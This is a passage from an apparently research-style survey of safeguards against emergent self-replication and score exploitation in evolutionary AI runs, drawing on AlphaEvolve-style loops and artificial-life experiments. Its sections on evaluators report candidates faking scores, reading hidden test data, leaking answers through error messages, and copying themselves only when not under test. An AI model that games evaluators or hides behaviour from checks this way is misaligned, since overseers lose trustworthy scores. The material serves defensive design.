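# Safeguards against emergent self-replication in evolutionary AI runs

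## How an evolutionary AI run works and how persistence can enter selection

An evolutionary AI run searches for a better program, AI agent or model by making many variants, scoring each on a task, and building the next variants from the highest scorers. Researchers have used such runs to find faster algorithms and new mathematical constructions, and the method is now sold commercially. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a service for which the customer supplies working code and the measures for judging it.

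A variant can also leave descendants for reasons unrelated to the task. It may last longer than the others, copy itself, or change its own score. If its descendants inherit the trait, the trait spreads, and the run drifts away from what the experimenter wanted. *Self-replication* means that a variant causes itself to be copied through its own operation. It is emergent when it arises and spreads in this way without anyone asking for it. The safeguards are mostly plain engineering: scoring code that variants cannot modify, no means of copying, caps on time and memory, a clean start for each variant, and a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what running code can read, write, start or contact. The purpose of each safeguard depends on how the loop works.

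### The loop

Two Google DeepMind systems that evolve computer programs make good examples. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described its successor. Leaving out the differences between them, a run goes like this:

1. A person writes a seed program and a scoring function. The seed can be crude. In AlphaEvolve, one-line functions that return constants will do, as long as the whole program runs. The person also marks the blocks of code that the run may change, and the rest stays as a fixed skeleton. Each variant that follows is a *candidate*: here a program, in other runs an agent's code or a set of model weights.
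2. The *selector*, the part of the run that decides which candidates become parents, picks one or more earlier programs, with a bias towards high scores.
3. The *variation operator* turns parents into a new candidate. In older evolutionary computing this was often random mutation. Here a large language model receives a prompt with the parent's code, some other past programs and their scores, and it replies with new code or an edit to the old.
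4. The *evaluator* runs the new candidate and gives it a *score*, the number by which the experimenter intends to select. If the task is to find a large graph (a network of points and links) with some property, the evaluator has the candidate build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. FunSearch throws out any program that overruns its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer.
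5. The candidate goes into the *archive*, the stored record of past candidates, their scores and their descent. The next parents come from there.

This cycle usually repeats hundreds to thousands of times, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). FunSearch, which used a faster and weaker language model, needed about a million samples.

A candidate's *genome* is the part that the run deliberately passes on to its descendants. In FunSearch the genome is a single function, and in AlphaEvolve it can be up to an entire file of code. It can also include more than code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists model weights, prompts, memory, tools and the overall architecture among the things that evolve in AI agents. A candidate's *execution state* is everything that running it leaves behind, such as files,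 caches, logs, memory contents and processes that are still running. The five steps don't include passing execution state to the next candidate, but they don't prevent it from getting there.

### The score and the number of descendants

Even a run working as intended selects on more than the score. FunSearch divides its archive into separate populations, or islands. To find a parent, it picks an island at random, then a group of programs with identical results, then a program within that group. The probability of picking a group rises exponentially with its score, and within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. If two programs tie for best, it uses the older one. Two candidates with the same score can therefore leave very different numbers of descendants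 because one is shorter or older.

That is harmless enough, since the experimenters chose these rules, but it shows that a candidate's score differs from its *realised reproduction*, the number of descendants it actually leaves by any route. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, makes the same distinction. A developer can influence reproduction through a score, a reward or a rule for weighting parents, while the actual rules of reproduction and the environment determine what a lineage contributes to later generations. Cadotte's example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. A weight that the developer specified helps to decide which agents become parents, and the rest of the set-up affects the result. Outside AI safety, *Effective Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems* also separates a genome's fitness from its success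 in producing offspring, because mutation and the other operators affect that success too.

A very simple model is enough to see why this matters:

w = s + c

Here w is how much a candidate actually reproduces per generation, s is the number of descendants the selector gives it, and c is the number of copies it makes of itself. Experimenters design s and usually assume that c is zero.

Now suppose a run contains two types. Type A is good at the task and makes no copies, so s = 1.5, c = 0 and w = 1.5. Type B is poor at the task but copies itself, with s = 0.5, c = 1.2 and w = 1.7. If only the selector counted, B would shrink to a third of its size relative to A in every generation and soon be gone. With its own copies included, B grows 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13, times as fast as A. Let B start at 1% of the population, which means 99 As for each B. If s and c stay fixed, the two types are equally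 common after t generations, where

(1.7/1.5)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.7/1.5) ≈ 4.595 / 0.125 ≈ 37.

B is worse at the task throughout, but it wins because its c is larger than the 1.0 gap between the two values of s. Deleting candidates at random to keep the population small does not help, because it shrinks both types in the same proportion.

With an archive of 70 programs, the size that *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives for the open-source system OpenEvolve, 37 complete turnovers require about 2,600 new candidates, which a long run produces. But the changes behind AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a faster way to multiply matrices, took only 15 mutations, and B would still be rare at the end of a run of that depth. The 37-generation estimate assumes that B copies itself at the pace of the selector, but B could copy itself faster. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible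 to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate, while copying a small file takes a fraction of a second. If nothing limits copying, c could be far above 1.2 per generation.

The fixed numbers favor B in two other ways. First, a selector that ranks candidates will give each A more descendants once A becomes scarce. If it gives 1.5 descendants per candidate on average, and always three to an A for each one to a B, then B stops rising at a quarter of the population, where A's s has reached 1.8 and B's total is 0.6 + 1.2, also 1.8. Second, the example assumes that every descendant of a B is a B. Cadotte's own model has a separate term for the types of offspring that a parent produces, and this term can change the outcome. If the language model's edits removed the copying code from every descendant that the selector gives to B, B would multiply by only 1.2 per generation and lose to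 A.

The more worrying candidate is probably one that loses no skill by copying itself. If it has the same skill as A (s = 1.5) and makes one extra copy for every ten candidates (c = 0.1), it grows from 1% of the population to parity with A in about 71 generations, and the scores look normal throughout.

### Three routes for persistence

*Persistence* means that a candidate or its content stays in the run for reasons other than how well it does the task. It can raise realised reproduction in three ways, and the safeguards have to block all three.

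The score can come to reward persistence, which inflates s in the model. The selector still works as designed, but the score no longer measures the task. Scores go wrong easily. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in work with AlphaEvolve, in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was an evaluator that checked only separate points for a condition meant to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. No program copied itself in that case. ThetaEvolve is a closer example, because its evaluator's output also serves as a reward for training the language model, and an exact copy of the best program so far would earn the same score as the original. Wang and colleagues therefore assign a penalty of −0.3 to a child that is identical to its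 parent, and they also penalise a child that matches any other program in the archive.

Copying can also bypass the selector, which the model represents as c. AlphaEvolve's published loop gives candidates little opportunity to do this. Six lines of controller code do all the sampling, editing and storing, and the candidate's own code runs only in the evaluation step. So c is zero as long as a running candidate cannot write to the archive or start further candidates. AI agents are a harder case, because people give them shells, network access and the ability to launch other agents for their work. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five properties for recognising a working evolutionary loop: autonomous replication or the creation of new instances, heritable changes, mechanisms of variation, selection pressures and access to an outside environment.

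Finally, a candidate can inherit something outside the genome. AlphaEvolve does something similar by design. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, the evolving programs are search procedures with a fixed time budget, and each new one starts from the best construction the run has found so far. Its score therefore depends partly on work that earlier programs did. The experimenters built this channel and know what passes through it, so the construction is as much a part of the genome as the code is. If a program instead leaves its construction in a cache file and a later program happens to read it, the effect on the score may be the same, but the archive has no record of the construction and the variation operator never touches it. A program could also pass on code that makes copies in this way. Rana and Singh include prompts, memories and tools among the things that can be inherited,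 and in an agent much of that is execution state unless somebody has decided otherwise.

A safeguard may close one of these routes without fully closing another. A *failure channel* is any route by which persistence can still raise realised reproduction despite a safeguard.

### Selection without intentions

None of this requires a candidate to want anything. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon three components of evolution by natural selection, none of which involves plans or wishes: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Type B could be a short script with no representation of itself, the run or the future. Biology has plenty of such cases. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*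 gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but evolved to manipulate mammals.

When a language model is the variation operator, it might write copying code because similar code was in its training data, or because copying looks like a sensible way to get through a large task. This affects how B first appears but not how it spreads afterwards.

This also separates emergent self-replication from a model that copies its weights because somebody asked it to. A researcher who tells a model to install itself on a second machine, and finds that it can, has measured an ability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite AI systems that copied themselves even without an explicit prompt, and they still call this "not yet a consequence of evolution". In emergent self-replication, copying has to become more common over the generations because the candidates that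 copy themselves leave more descendants. Experiments with much simpler programs have produced this kind. The two can overlap if a model that can already copy itself becomes a candidate in a run, because variation then has to add very little.

### Breeder runs and ecosystem runs

In a *breeder* run, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* run, selection arises without human direction, from whatever lets candidates last and multiply in an open environment.

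Müller, Steels and Szathmáry introduced this pair of terms in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI (abstract in The Living Library). In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry also emphasizes selection pressures and who controls reproduction, though he thinks the danger is further off than they do. The underlying contrast is an old one in the field. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares runs that have a scoring function to horse breeding, and contrasts them with runs that have no explicit target, in which programs compete for resources such as processor time and storage space.

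According to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), Thomas Ray, who built the artificial-life system Tierra, had its organisms make their own offspring so that they would be "free to invent their own fitness functions". That freedom is the point of the experiment for researchers studying life, but it is a fault to guard against for those who want a faster algorithm.

Robots are an intermediate case. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews experiments in which robots exchange genomes with others nearby while they work, with no central selector. The experimenter may define an objective, but a robot's evolved behaviour largely determines whether it meets others at all. Without an objective, the robots still compete in how well they spread their genomes. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*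 points out that the task may even require behaviour at odds with the environment, which makes performing it risky.

A run can also move from one kind to the other without anyone changing a setting. With the original numbers for types A and B, the selector accounts for about 99% of new candidates at the start, 63% (2.0 out of every 3.2) when the two types are equally common, and 29% once B has taken over. The experimenter still sets the criteria and chooses parents, but by then most reproduction happens outside the selector.

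According to the HUN-REN Centre's account of the evolvable-AI paper, any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. The model supports a weaker claim, because a leak that allows c = 0.8 still leaves type B with a total of 1.3, below A's 1.5. But any leak gives an advantage to a candidate that scores as well as the best and copies itself without penalty.

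## Experiments in which programs began to copy themselves

A way around the selector matters only if some candidate uses it. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have spent decades on systems where programs multiply only by copying themselves. Some of these systems started with a self-copying program that a person had written, while others started with random bytes from which self-copying programs emerged. They show how copying begins, how it spreads and how it affects work on a task, although nobody built them to find faster algorithms.

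### A hand-written copier and its parasites

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a computer with room for 60,000 instructions in its memory, which he simulated partly for safety. Each run began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. As Ray explains in *The Tierran Ancestor*, he first wrote it to debug the simulator, and it can only copy itself. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory of that size. Then it copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the copy its own processor, and both programs then run. Each cycle takes a little over 800 steps.

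Programs in Tierra have no task and get no score. They compete for memory and processor time, which the simulated operating system rations. A "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the processor. A "reaper" starts removing programs once the memory is about 80% full. It generally removes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves up the queue. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born".

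After about 400,000 steps, the ancestor has about 375 descendants, which fill the memory. The simulator also flips bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so the descendants soon begin to differ.

Parasites typically appeared in Tierra within the first few million steps. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, which left its offspring without a copying routine. Programs in Tierra can read and execute a neighbour's code but can't write over it, so the 45-instruction program used the copying routine of a full-length program nearby. If every program gets equal turns on the processor, shorter programs have an advantage because they have less to copy.

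These parasites could not replace their hosts entirely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copying routine, and the reaper removed them as their errors mounted. Later runs produced hosts that resisted parasites, parasites that overcame this resistance, and "hyper-parasites" that captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

Parasites, which rely on other programs to be copied, are hard to safeguard against because a search for copying code would miss them. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied parasites in Stringmol, a system in which programs copy whatever they bind to. They seeded 20 runs with a hand-written copier. Short parasites that copied nothing themselves arose almost immediately, and 12 of the 20 runs went extinct. In one surviving run, the copiers evolved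 checks on their partners' code, which at one point left only 323 of 5,671 reactions parasitic.

### Copiers from random bytes

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand, so Tierra doesn't show whether one would arise on its own. Older systems suggested that one could. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes Nils Barricelli's "numerical organisms", in which self-replicating structures emerged from populations of simple interacting elements.

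*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programs would begin to copy themselves, starting with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The experiment used BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Code and data share the same memory, so a running program can rewrite itself and whatever lies next to it.

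In each round, or epoch, the system picks pairs of programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the 128 bytes as one program, up to a fixed limit. Then it cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the "soup". It never adds or removes a program, and nothing measures how good any program is. A copier in this world is a program S that writes its own bytes over its partner F:

S + F → 2S

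Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers with a measure based partly on how well the whole soup of programs compresses, since many near-identical programs compress well. Once established, a copier fills half the soup in about log n epochs, where n is the number of programs. For 131,072 programs, that is about 17 doublings. If programs can meet only their neighbours on a grid, the time grows with the length of the grid's sides instead.

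A program that can copy itself may still fail to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one hand-written copier in a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. A lone copier is the second program in its pair half the time, and its partner's code may then destroy it before it runs.

Whether copiers arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. A variant that allows a 25-byte copier produced none either. But hand-written copiers often took over quickly in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so a language that makes copying hard to discover gives little protection once a copier exists.

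#### Where the first copier comes from

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the emergence of self-copying programs to interactions between programs. Takeovers by these copiers were about as common without random mutation as with it. When the researchers stopped random runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover, so copiers were rarely present from the start.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, who include two of the 2024 authors, have since challenged this explanation. They built a detector that tests a single program for copying, by running it and its offspring against random partners over five generations. It can therefore find a copier that would die out before taking over. They then counted how many programs different methods had to test, on average, before finding the first copier:

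| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart, so a copy lands in the right place.

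Writing a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does, which could make the comparison with the soup unfair. Knierim and colleagues also tried a random search that changed about one byte in 200 at each step. It needed 1.9 million programs with the best mix of bytes, still fewer than the soup, but 950 million with evenly distributed bytes. Random search therefore does well if it draws from the right distribution and very badly otherwise.

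Interaction is still necessary for a copier to spread. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues limited how far copied material could build on earlier copying. They undid any interaction that exceeded the limit, restoring both programs to their previous state. Copiers kept appearing but no longer took over.

I would not expect the rarity of self-copying programs among random bytes to carry over to an AI run, because a language model's output is nothing like evenly distributed bytes and its training data contains code for copying. The safeguards therefore can't rely on copiers being rare and have to stop copies from spreading.

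### Copying in competition with a task

Neither Tierra nor the BFF soup rewards useful work. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task but left the programs to do any copying themselves. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The programs were spread across 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n.

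Every epoch, each program had a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes would change at random. A program due to interact first took a test: it ran alone on three numbers between 0 and 15 and had to return the right value for each. The result set its probability p of going on to interact:

p = 1 − C × k/512 if it passed  
p = 0.3 if it failed

Here k is the average number of steps the program used, 512 is the most it could use, and C, normally 0.3, sets the size of the runtime penalty. The program was then joined to a partner and run, as in BFF, and the two halves of the result replaced the originals. The partner was a neighbour in 95% of cases and otherwise could come from any niche.

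Passing the test did not give a program any descendants. It only gave the program more chances to make some. The earlier model, w = s + c, therefore needs a different form here, roughly

w = p × r

where r is the number of copies the program makes per interaction. A perfect solver that can't copy has r = 0, and sooner or later a copier writes over it. A copier that fails every test still gets at least 30% of the opportunities of one that passes.

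#### Why the number of solved tasks fell

Over a million epochs, copying and problem-solving both emerged reliably, but in between, the number of solved tasks went down. (A task counted as solved once at least 10% of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs.)

The first successful copiers used a method that Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, in which one instruction loads two bytes and the next pushes them into the partner's memory. The method has no loop, so a program has to repeat this pair of instructions 16 times to copy all 32 bytes. The repetitions fill the entire program and leave no room for arithmetic. As these copiers spread, they overwrote programs that could do the sums.

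Later, a more compact copier took over. It used the Z80's LDIR instruction, which copies a whole block of memory. Such a copier can be as short as four bytes, which leaves 28 for the polynomial. The number of solved tasks recovered and then exceeded its earlier level.

LDIR copiers survive mutation better than Load–Push copiers, and they also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the test, so the test should not be credited with this recovery. It did make the change much faster, because a program that could both copy and calculate got more interactions. This was possible only because the processor happened to have an instruction that let programs copy themselves in only a few bytes. If every copier had needed all 32 bytes, no program could have both copied itself and solved a task.

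#### What happened without the block-copy instructions

Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Load–Push copiers still arose, but copiers that used LDD eventually replaced them. LDD copies only one byte, so these programs had to build their own loop around it. Cicala and colleagues tested this method with an 11-byte example.

The new copiers took over much more slowly, and they did so consistently only when the programs had a task to solve. Without a task, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Here the task pushed evolution towards a better copier. Removing particular instructions delayed the takeover, but the programs could still write into each other's memory, and almost any instruction that writes can become part of a copier.

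#### Programs that behaved differently in the test

Cicala and colleagues varied the runtime penalty, C, from 0 to 0.7 across 800 runs. At 0.7, a program that passed the test but used every available step had no better chance of interacting than one that failed. As the penalty rose, programs used fewer steps, usually because they evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs halted early only in the test. The test differed from an interaction in the starting value of one of the processor's registers, a small storage slot. In the test, the register held the input number, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16, while in an interaction it always started at zero. Some programs came to branch on this value, so they stopped in the test but carried on when they had a partner to copy themselves into. Others skipped the copying step during the test, when it achieved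 nothing, and saved 32 to 46 steps. At the normal penalty, this saving raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points (0.3 × 32/512 ≈ 0.019 and 0.3 × 46/512 ≈ 0.027).

This behaviour became more common as the penalty rose, though the correlation was weak (0.21) and it never became the majority strategy. The separation between the test and the rest of the program's life failed because the same code ran in both and could detect which one it was running in. Filling the register the same way in both would remove this particular clue.

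The resulting programs copied themselves in normal operation but not under examination. In an AI run, such a candidate could score well and have a normal runtime, and the evaluator would never detect any copying.

#### What the search lost by letting programs copy themselves

For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system did the copying. Instead of running the joined programs, it replaced the second with an exact copy of the first, and it discarded anything a program wrote during its test. Everything else stayed the same. They ran each version 2,000 times:

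| Tasks | Programs copy themselves | System copies programs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | solved in most runs | solved in most runs |
| Quadratic | about 50–60% of runs | over 96% of runs |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% of runs | 21.0–30.8% of runs |

When the system did the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and their code was passed on without copying errors. In the test, a program that had evolved to double a number and also had to copy itself took 55 steps, 46 of them for copying. The equivalent program took five steps when the system did the copying.

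The one distinctive effect of self-copying was that solutions to a given task came from a wider range of earlier tasks, even when Cicala and colleagues adjusted the mutation rates. This may interest people who study evolution, but it did not help solve the tasks.

The experiment also shows that a search can need exchange between candidates. When niches could not exchange programs, they solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Giving a single task the whole population, 32 times as many programs as a niche had, did not make up for the missing exchange. But exchange worked at least as well when the system made the copies, so a run can share partial solutions without letting candidates spread them on their own.

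### The conditions the experiments share

The soups that produced copiers from random bytes have three design features in common:

1. Programs can write over one another. More generally, a program can write to a place from which another program will later run.
2. The writes persist after the program stops.
3. No outside program does the copying, so a program has descendants only if its own code, or another program's, copies it.

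Tierra fits the general form of the first condition, since its programs write into free memory and not over living neighbours. Free memory includes space left by programs the reaper has removed, so one program's death still makes room for another's copy.

A mathematical result also suggests that the first condition matters. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) describes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule, which can carry out any computation but can't support non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements halt when they meet or when they enter territory that another has marked, so they can't pass information to each other. The ability to carry out any computation is therefore not enough for non-trivial self-replication. However, the proof concerns one specially designed automaton, and isolation in a real computer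 is rarely so complete.

The best evidence for the second condition is the experiment in which Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions and restored both programs. Copiers arose but could not take over. The version of the Z80 soup with built-in copying bears on the third condition. Code for self-copying brought no advantage in that version, and the evolved programs that Cicala and colleagues examined did not contain it.

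I think the third condition is the least strict. In all of these soups, self-copying was the only way to reproduce. In most AI runs, an external selector copies the candidates, but a candidate could still add copies of its own (c in the earlier model) if the first two conditions hold. None of these experiments combined the two kinds of copying.

The three conditions do not always make self-replication likely. All three held in SUBLEQ, and hand-written copiers spread, but no copier arose from random bytes, perhaps because even the shortest was too long to find by chance.

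### Language-model-driven search

Today's searches driven by language models generally don't meet the third condition, because selection and copying happen outside the candidates. *TurboEvolve* (2026) and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) both describe this design as standard. The language model doesn't reproduce either, unlike the models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026).

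Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the set-up. If each candidate runs in a fresh environment that the system then deletes, it can't write over another candidate, and nothing it writes lasts. If candidates share a disk, both conditions may hold without anyone intending it. The risk is higher with AI agents, since they often work in shared folders and keep notes for later sessions. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind Viruses* that text can spread between agents through messages and memory files, although they had deliberately evolved the text to spread.

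Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a useful borderline case. Programs called warriors fight for control of a shared memory. Any warrior can overwrite any other, and copying oneself to several places is a standard strategy. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and edit warriors. Copies that a warrior makes during a battle may help it survive and so improve its score, but they don't enter the archive from which the next warriors come. Self-copying can therefore give a warrior an advantage only through the selector (s), not by going around it (c). The archive also sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best of each kind. A warrior that multiplies a lot can therefore keep its place even if a different kind of warrior scores higher. Multiplying is a legitimate tactic in this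 game, but a similar rule could protect unwanted copiers elsewhere.

The language model may also help some content persist even if no candidate writes to anything. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that repeated editing by a language model steers programs towards forms that its training data favours. If a model tends to keep or reinsert a certain piece of code, that code could spread to later candidates regardless of its merit. A ban on self-copying would not prevent this, because the code would persist without replicating itself.

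As of December 2026, no published report appears to describe candidates in a language-model-driven evolutionary search spreading by copying themselves. The nearest reported problem is candidates that exploit the scoring system. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* lists "evaluator-specific hacks" among the ways a candidate can differ from its ancestors.

This absence is some reassurance, and it is what one would expect if outside copying and routine isolation are the main safeguards against self-replication. But it's weaker evidence than it may seem. A single run can produce hundreds of distinct programs, and the usual records trace descent only through the parents that the search procedure chose. Those records would not include a copy made outside that procedure, so someone would have to look for it in the files and processes that candidates leave behind.

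## Evaluators that candidates cannot read or change

*Evaluator isolation* is the safeguard against candidates that exploit the scoring system. It keeps the evaluator and its test data out of the candidates' reach, so they can't tamper with their scores or find out the answers. In the model w = s + c, this protects s, the selector's part, but has no effect on c, the candidate's own copies.

### Four separate properties

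An isolated evaluator has four properties:

- Candidates cannot alter the scoring code.
- Candidates cannot write the score.
- Candidates cannot read the hidden test data.
- Candidates cannot learn hidden data from feedback, meaning anything that the run reports after an evaluation.

An evaluator can lack any one of these and still have the other three. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of each failure, found while adapting evaluators from earlier research. AgentDiscover is a search system in which a coding agent (a language model that can write and run code) plans the search and writes the candidates.

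The four examples come from two tasks. One is to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The other, known as EPLB, is to write a program that spreads the parts of a large language model evenly across processors. The evaluator tests each EPLB program on the next recorded workload, which the program is supposed to predict.

| Property that failed | Weak boundary | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
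| No altering the scoring code | Candidates ran in the same process as the scorer | Signal task: a score of 200 million | Score in a separate process |
| No writing the score | The evaluator accepted a score from the candidate's own output | Signal task: a score of 1 billion | Accept only the proposed solution |
| No reading hidden data | Candidates ran where they could open the file of future workloads | EPLB: balance score up from 0.25 to 0.44 | Put an empty directory in place of the private data |
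| No learning from feedback | The run returned whatever candidates printed | EPLB: score up from 0.153 to 0.201 | Withhold printed output and error text |

A candidate can report its own score without changing the scoring code or reading hidden data. The two EPLB leaks were also independent of each other, so closing off the file would not have stopped candidates from printing the workloads the evaluator gave them as input. Because every evaluation replayed the same workloads in the same order, later candidates could carry the answers in their code.

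Anyone who looks at the results will notice scores of 200 million and 1 billion in a task where the best legitimate result is about 0.79. Leaks of hidden data are harder to spot. The five search systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared on EPLB scored between 0.127 and 0.153, and a result of 0.201 would have looked like good research.

The readable file also shows that isolating the agent is not enough. The agent's sandbox blocked access to the future workloads, but the programs the agent submitted ran elsewhere, where they could read the file. A blocklist that rejects programs containing certain keywords did not stop them. It can catch only the listed wordings, and a program can refer to a file in many other ways. Keeping the file out of the environment where the programs run prevents them from reading it, however they refer to it.

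### From submission to score

The full design in *AgentDiscover* keeps the agent, the candidates it writes and the scorer in separate places. A candidate goes through it like this:

1. Before the search begins, the system stores the hidden data where no agent can see it. The agent works in a container, a closed environment with its own files, which holds the agent's working folder and the task's public files. The system never mounts the evaluator in this container, so the agent has no path to it. The working folder also starts with a fresh version history, which can't contain an old copy of the evaluator.
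2. When the agent submits a candidate, a server outside the container collects the program and runs a copy in a second container, with resource limits and normally without network access.
3. The candidate receives only the task's public inputs and returns only its proposed solution.
4. The evaluator checks that the solution is a valid answer to the task.
5. A process that no candidate code has entered computes the score.
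6. The server records the score and sends it to the agent with a standard progress message. It withholds everything the candidate printed and the text of any errors.

Returning the solution in step 3 needs particular care because a common Python format for saved objects can run code when a program opens the file. One evaluator, for a task about reordering database tables, loaded candidates' answers in this format, so an answer could run code inside the scoring process. Farahbakhsh and colleagues restricted the loader to the data types the task needs.

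The check in step 4 matters even without tampering. The evaluator for the table task did not check that the returned table was a rearrangement of the original, and a meaningless table scored 0.994, against 0.737 for the best honest answer. The evaluator for the signal task did not check the output's length, and an output that was far too short scored 0.9259, which was AgentDiscover's top score under the original evaluator. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the check and reran the competing systems, AgentDiscover's best score was 0.7948, and its lead over the next-best system shrank from 0.103 to 0.016.

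The archive also needs protection, because even an isolated scorer is useless if an agent can edit the score afterwards. In AgentDiscover, agents can search the whole archive, but the database rejects any search that tries to write to it. Agents can add to the archive only through a few fixed tools, none of which sets a score. The server itself determines which session each request comes from, so one agent can't pass as another.

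Withholding error text makes it harder for a programmer to fix errors. AgentDiscover reduces this problem by letting the agent test its program on public material in its own container before submitting it. The agent can see every error there, and none of them can contain hidden data.

Some gaps remain. The agent needs a network connection to reach the language model that drives it. AgentDiscover removes the agent's web tools by default, and the prompt forbids looking up other people's results, but the agent could disobey the prompt. One of the container systems that AgentDiscover supports also can't switch off a candidate's network access, although Farahbakhsh and colleagues used a different one for their experiments.

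### What errors and scores give away

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes runs with much weaker protection. The system has several islands, each run by a coding agent that keeps the same conversation throughout the search. Candidates ran as ordinary programs on the host machine, without an operating-system sandbox. The agents were told to stay within their own directory, but no technical barrier kept them there. After the runs, Peng and colleagues searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs of access to the evaluator, and reviewed everything suspicious by hand.

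One audit covered 90 runs on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. Of the 131 evaluations that failed, 120 returned an error message that included the evaluator's full file path. No candidate used the path or read files outside its temporary directory, and the evaluator's file never appeared in the models' reasoning.

In two runs, a candidate did use error messages to return values it had computed. In both, Peng and colleagues had removed the agents' tool for running experiments to measure how much experiments helped. One candidate tested about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated, then returned the rankings in an error message. Another returned its internal counters. No hidden data leaked, but the agents had regained part of their ability to run experiments.

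#### A leak that spread between islands

A second set of runs, in which agents had to recover equations from data, had a real leak. Again the agents had no tool for experiments and no access to the data. On one equation, an error message on one island revealed the evaluator's location. Later candidates on that island found the training data, used it to work out a frequency in the equation, and returned the frequency through error messages. It then reached the other two islands by migration, the periodic exchange of good programs. Candidates in six other runs searched for the data but didn't find it.

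Peng and colleagues discarded these runs and repeated them with two fixes. A failed evaluation now returned only the type of error and where it occurred in the program, plus an explanation if the evaluator itself had rejected the candidate. The evaluator also rejected any candidate that imported anything beyond two mathematical libraries or called functions for opening files or running other code. In the repeated runs, 14 submissions still contained attempts to get values out of the evaluation, but none succeeded.

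The 120 unused disclosures are therefore weak evidence that revealing a path is harmless. The agents in the packing and scheduling runs may have had less reason to use it, since the task description explained how to generate realistic test cases. In the equation runs, the data would have given them the answer directly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that only an operating-system sandbox would enforce the limits on file access. In such a sandbox, knowing the evaluator's location would not let a candidate open it.

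#### The score as a source of information

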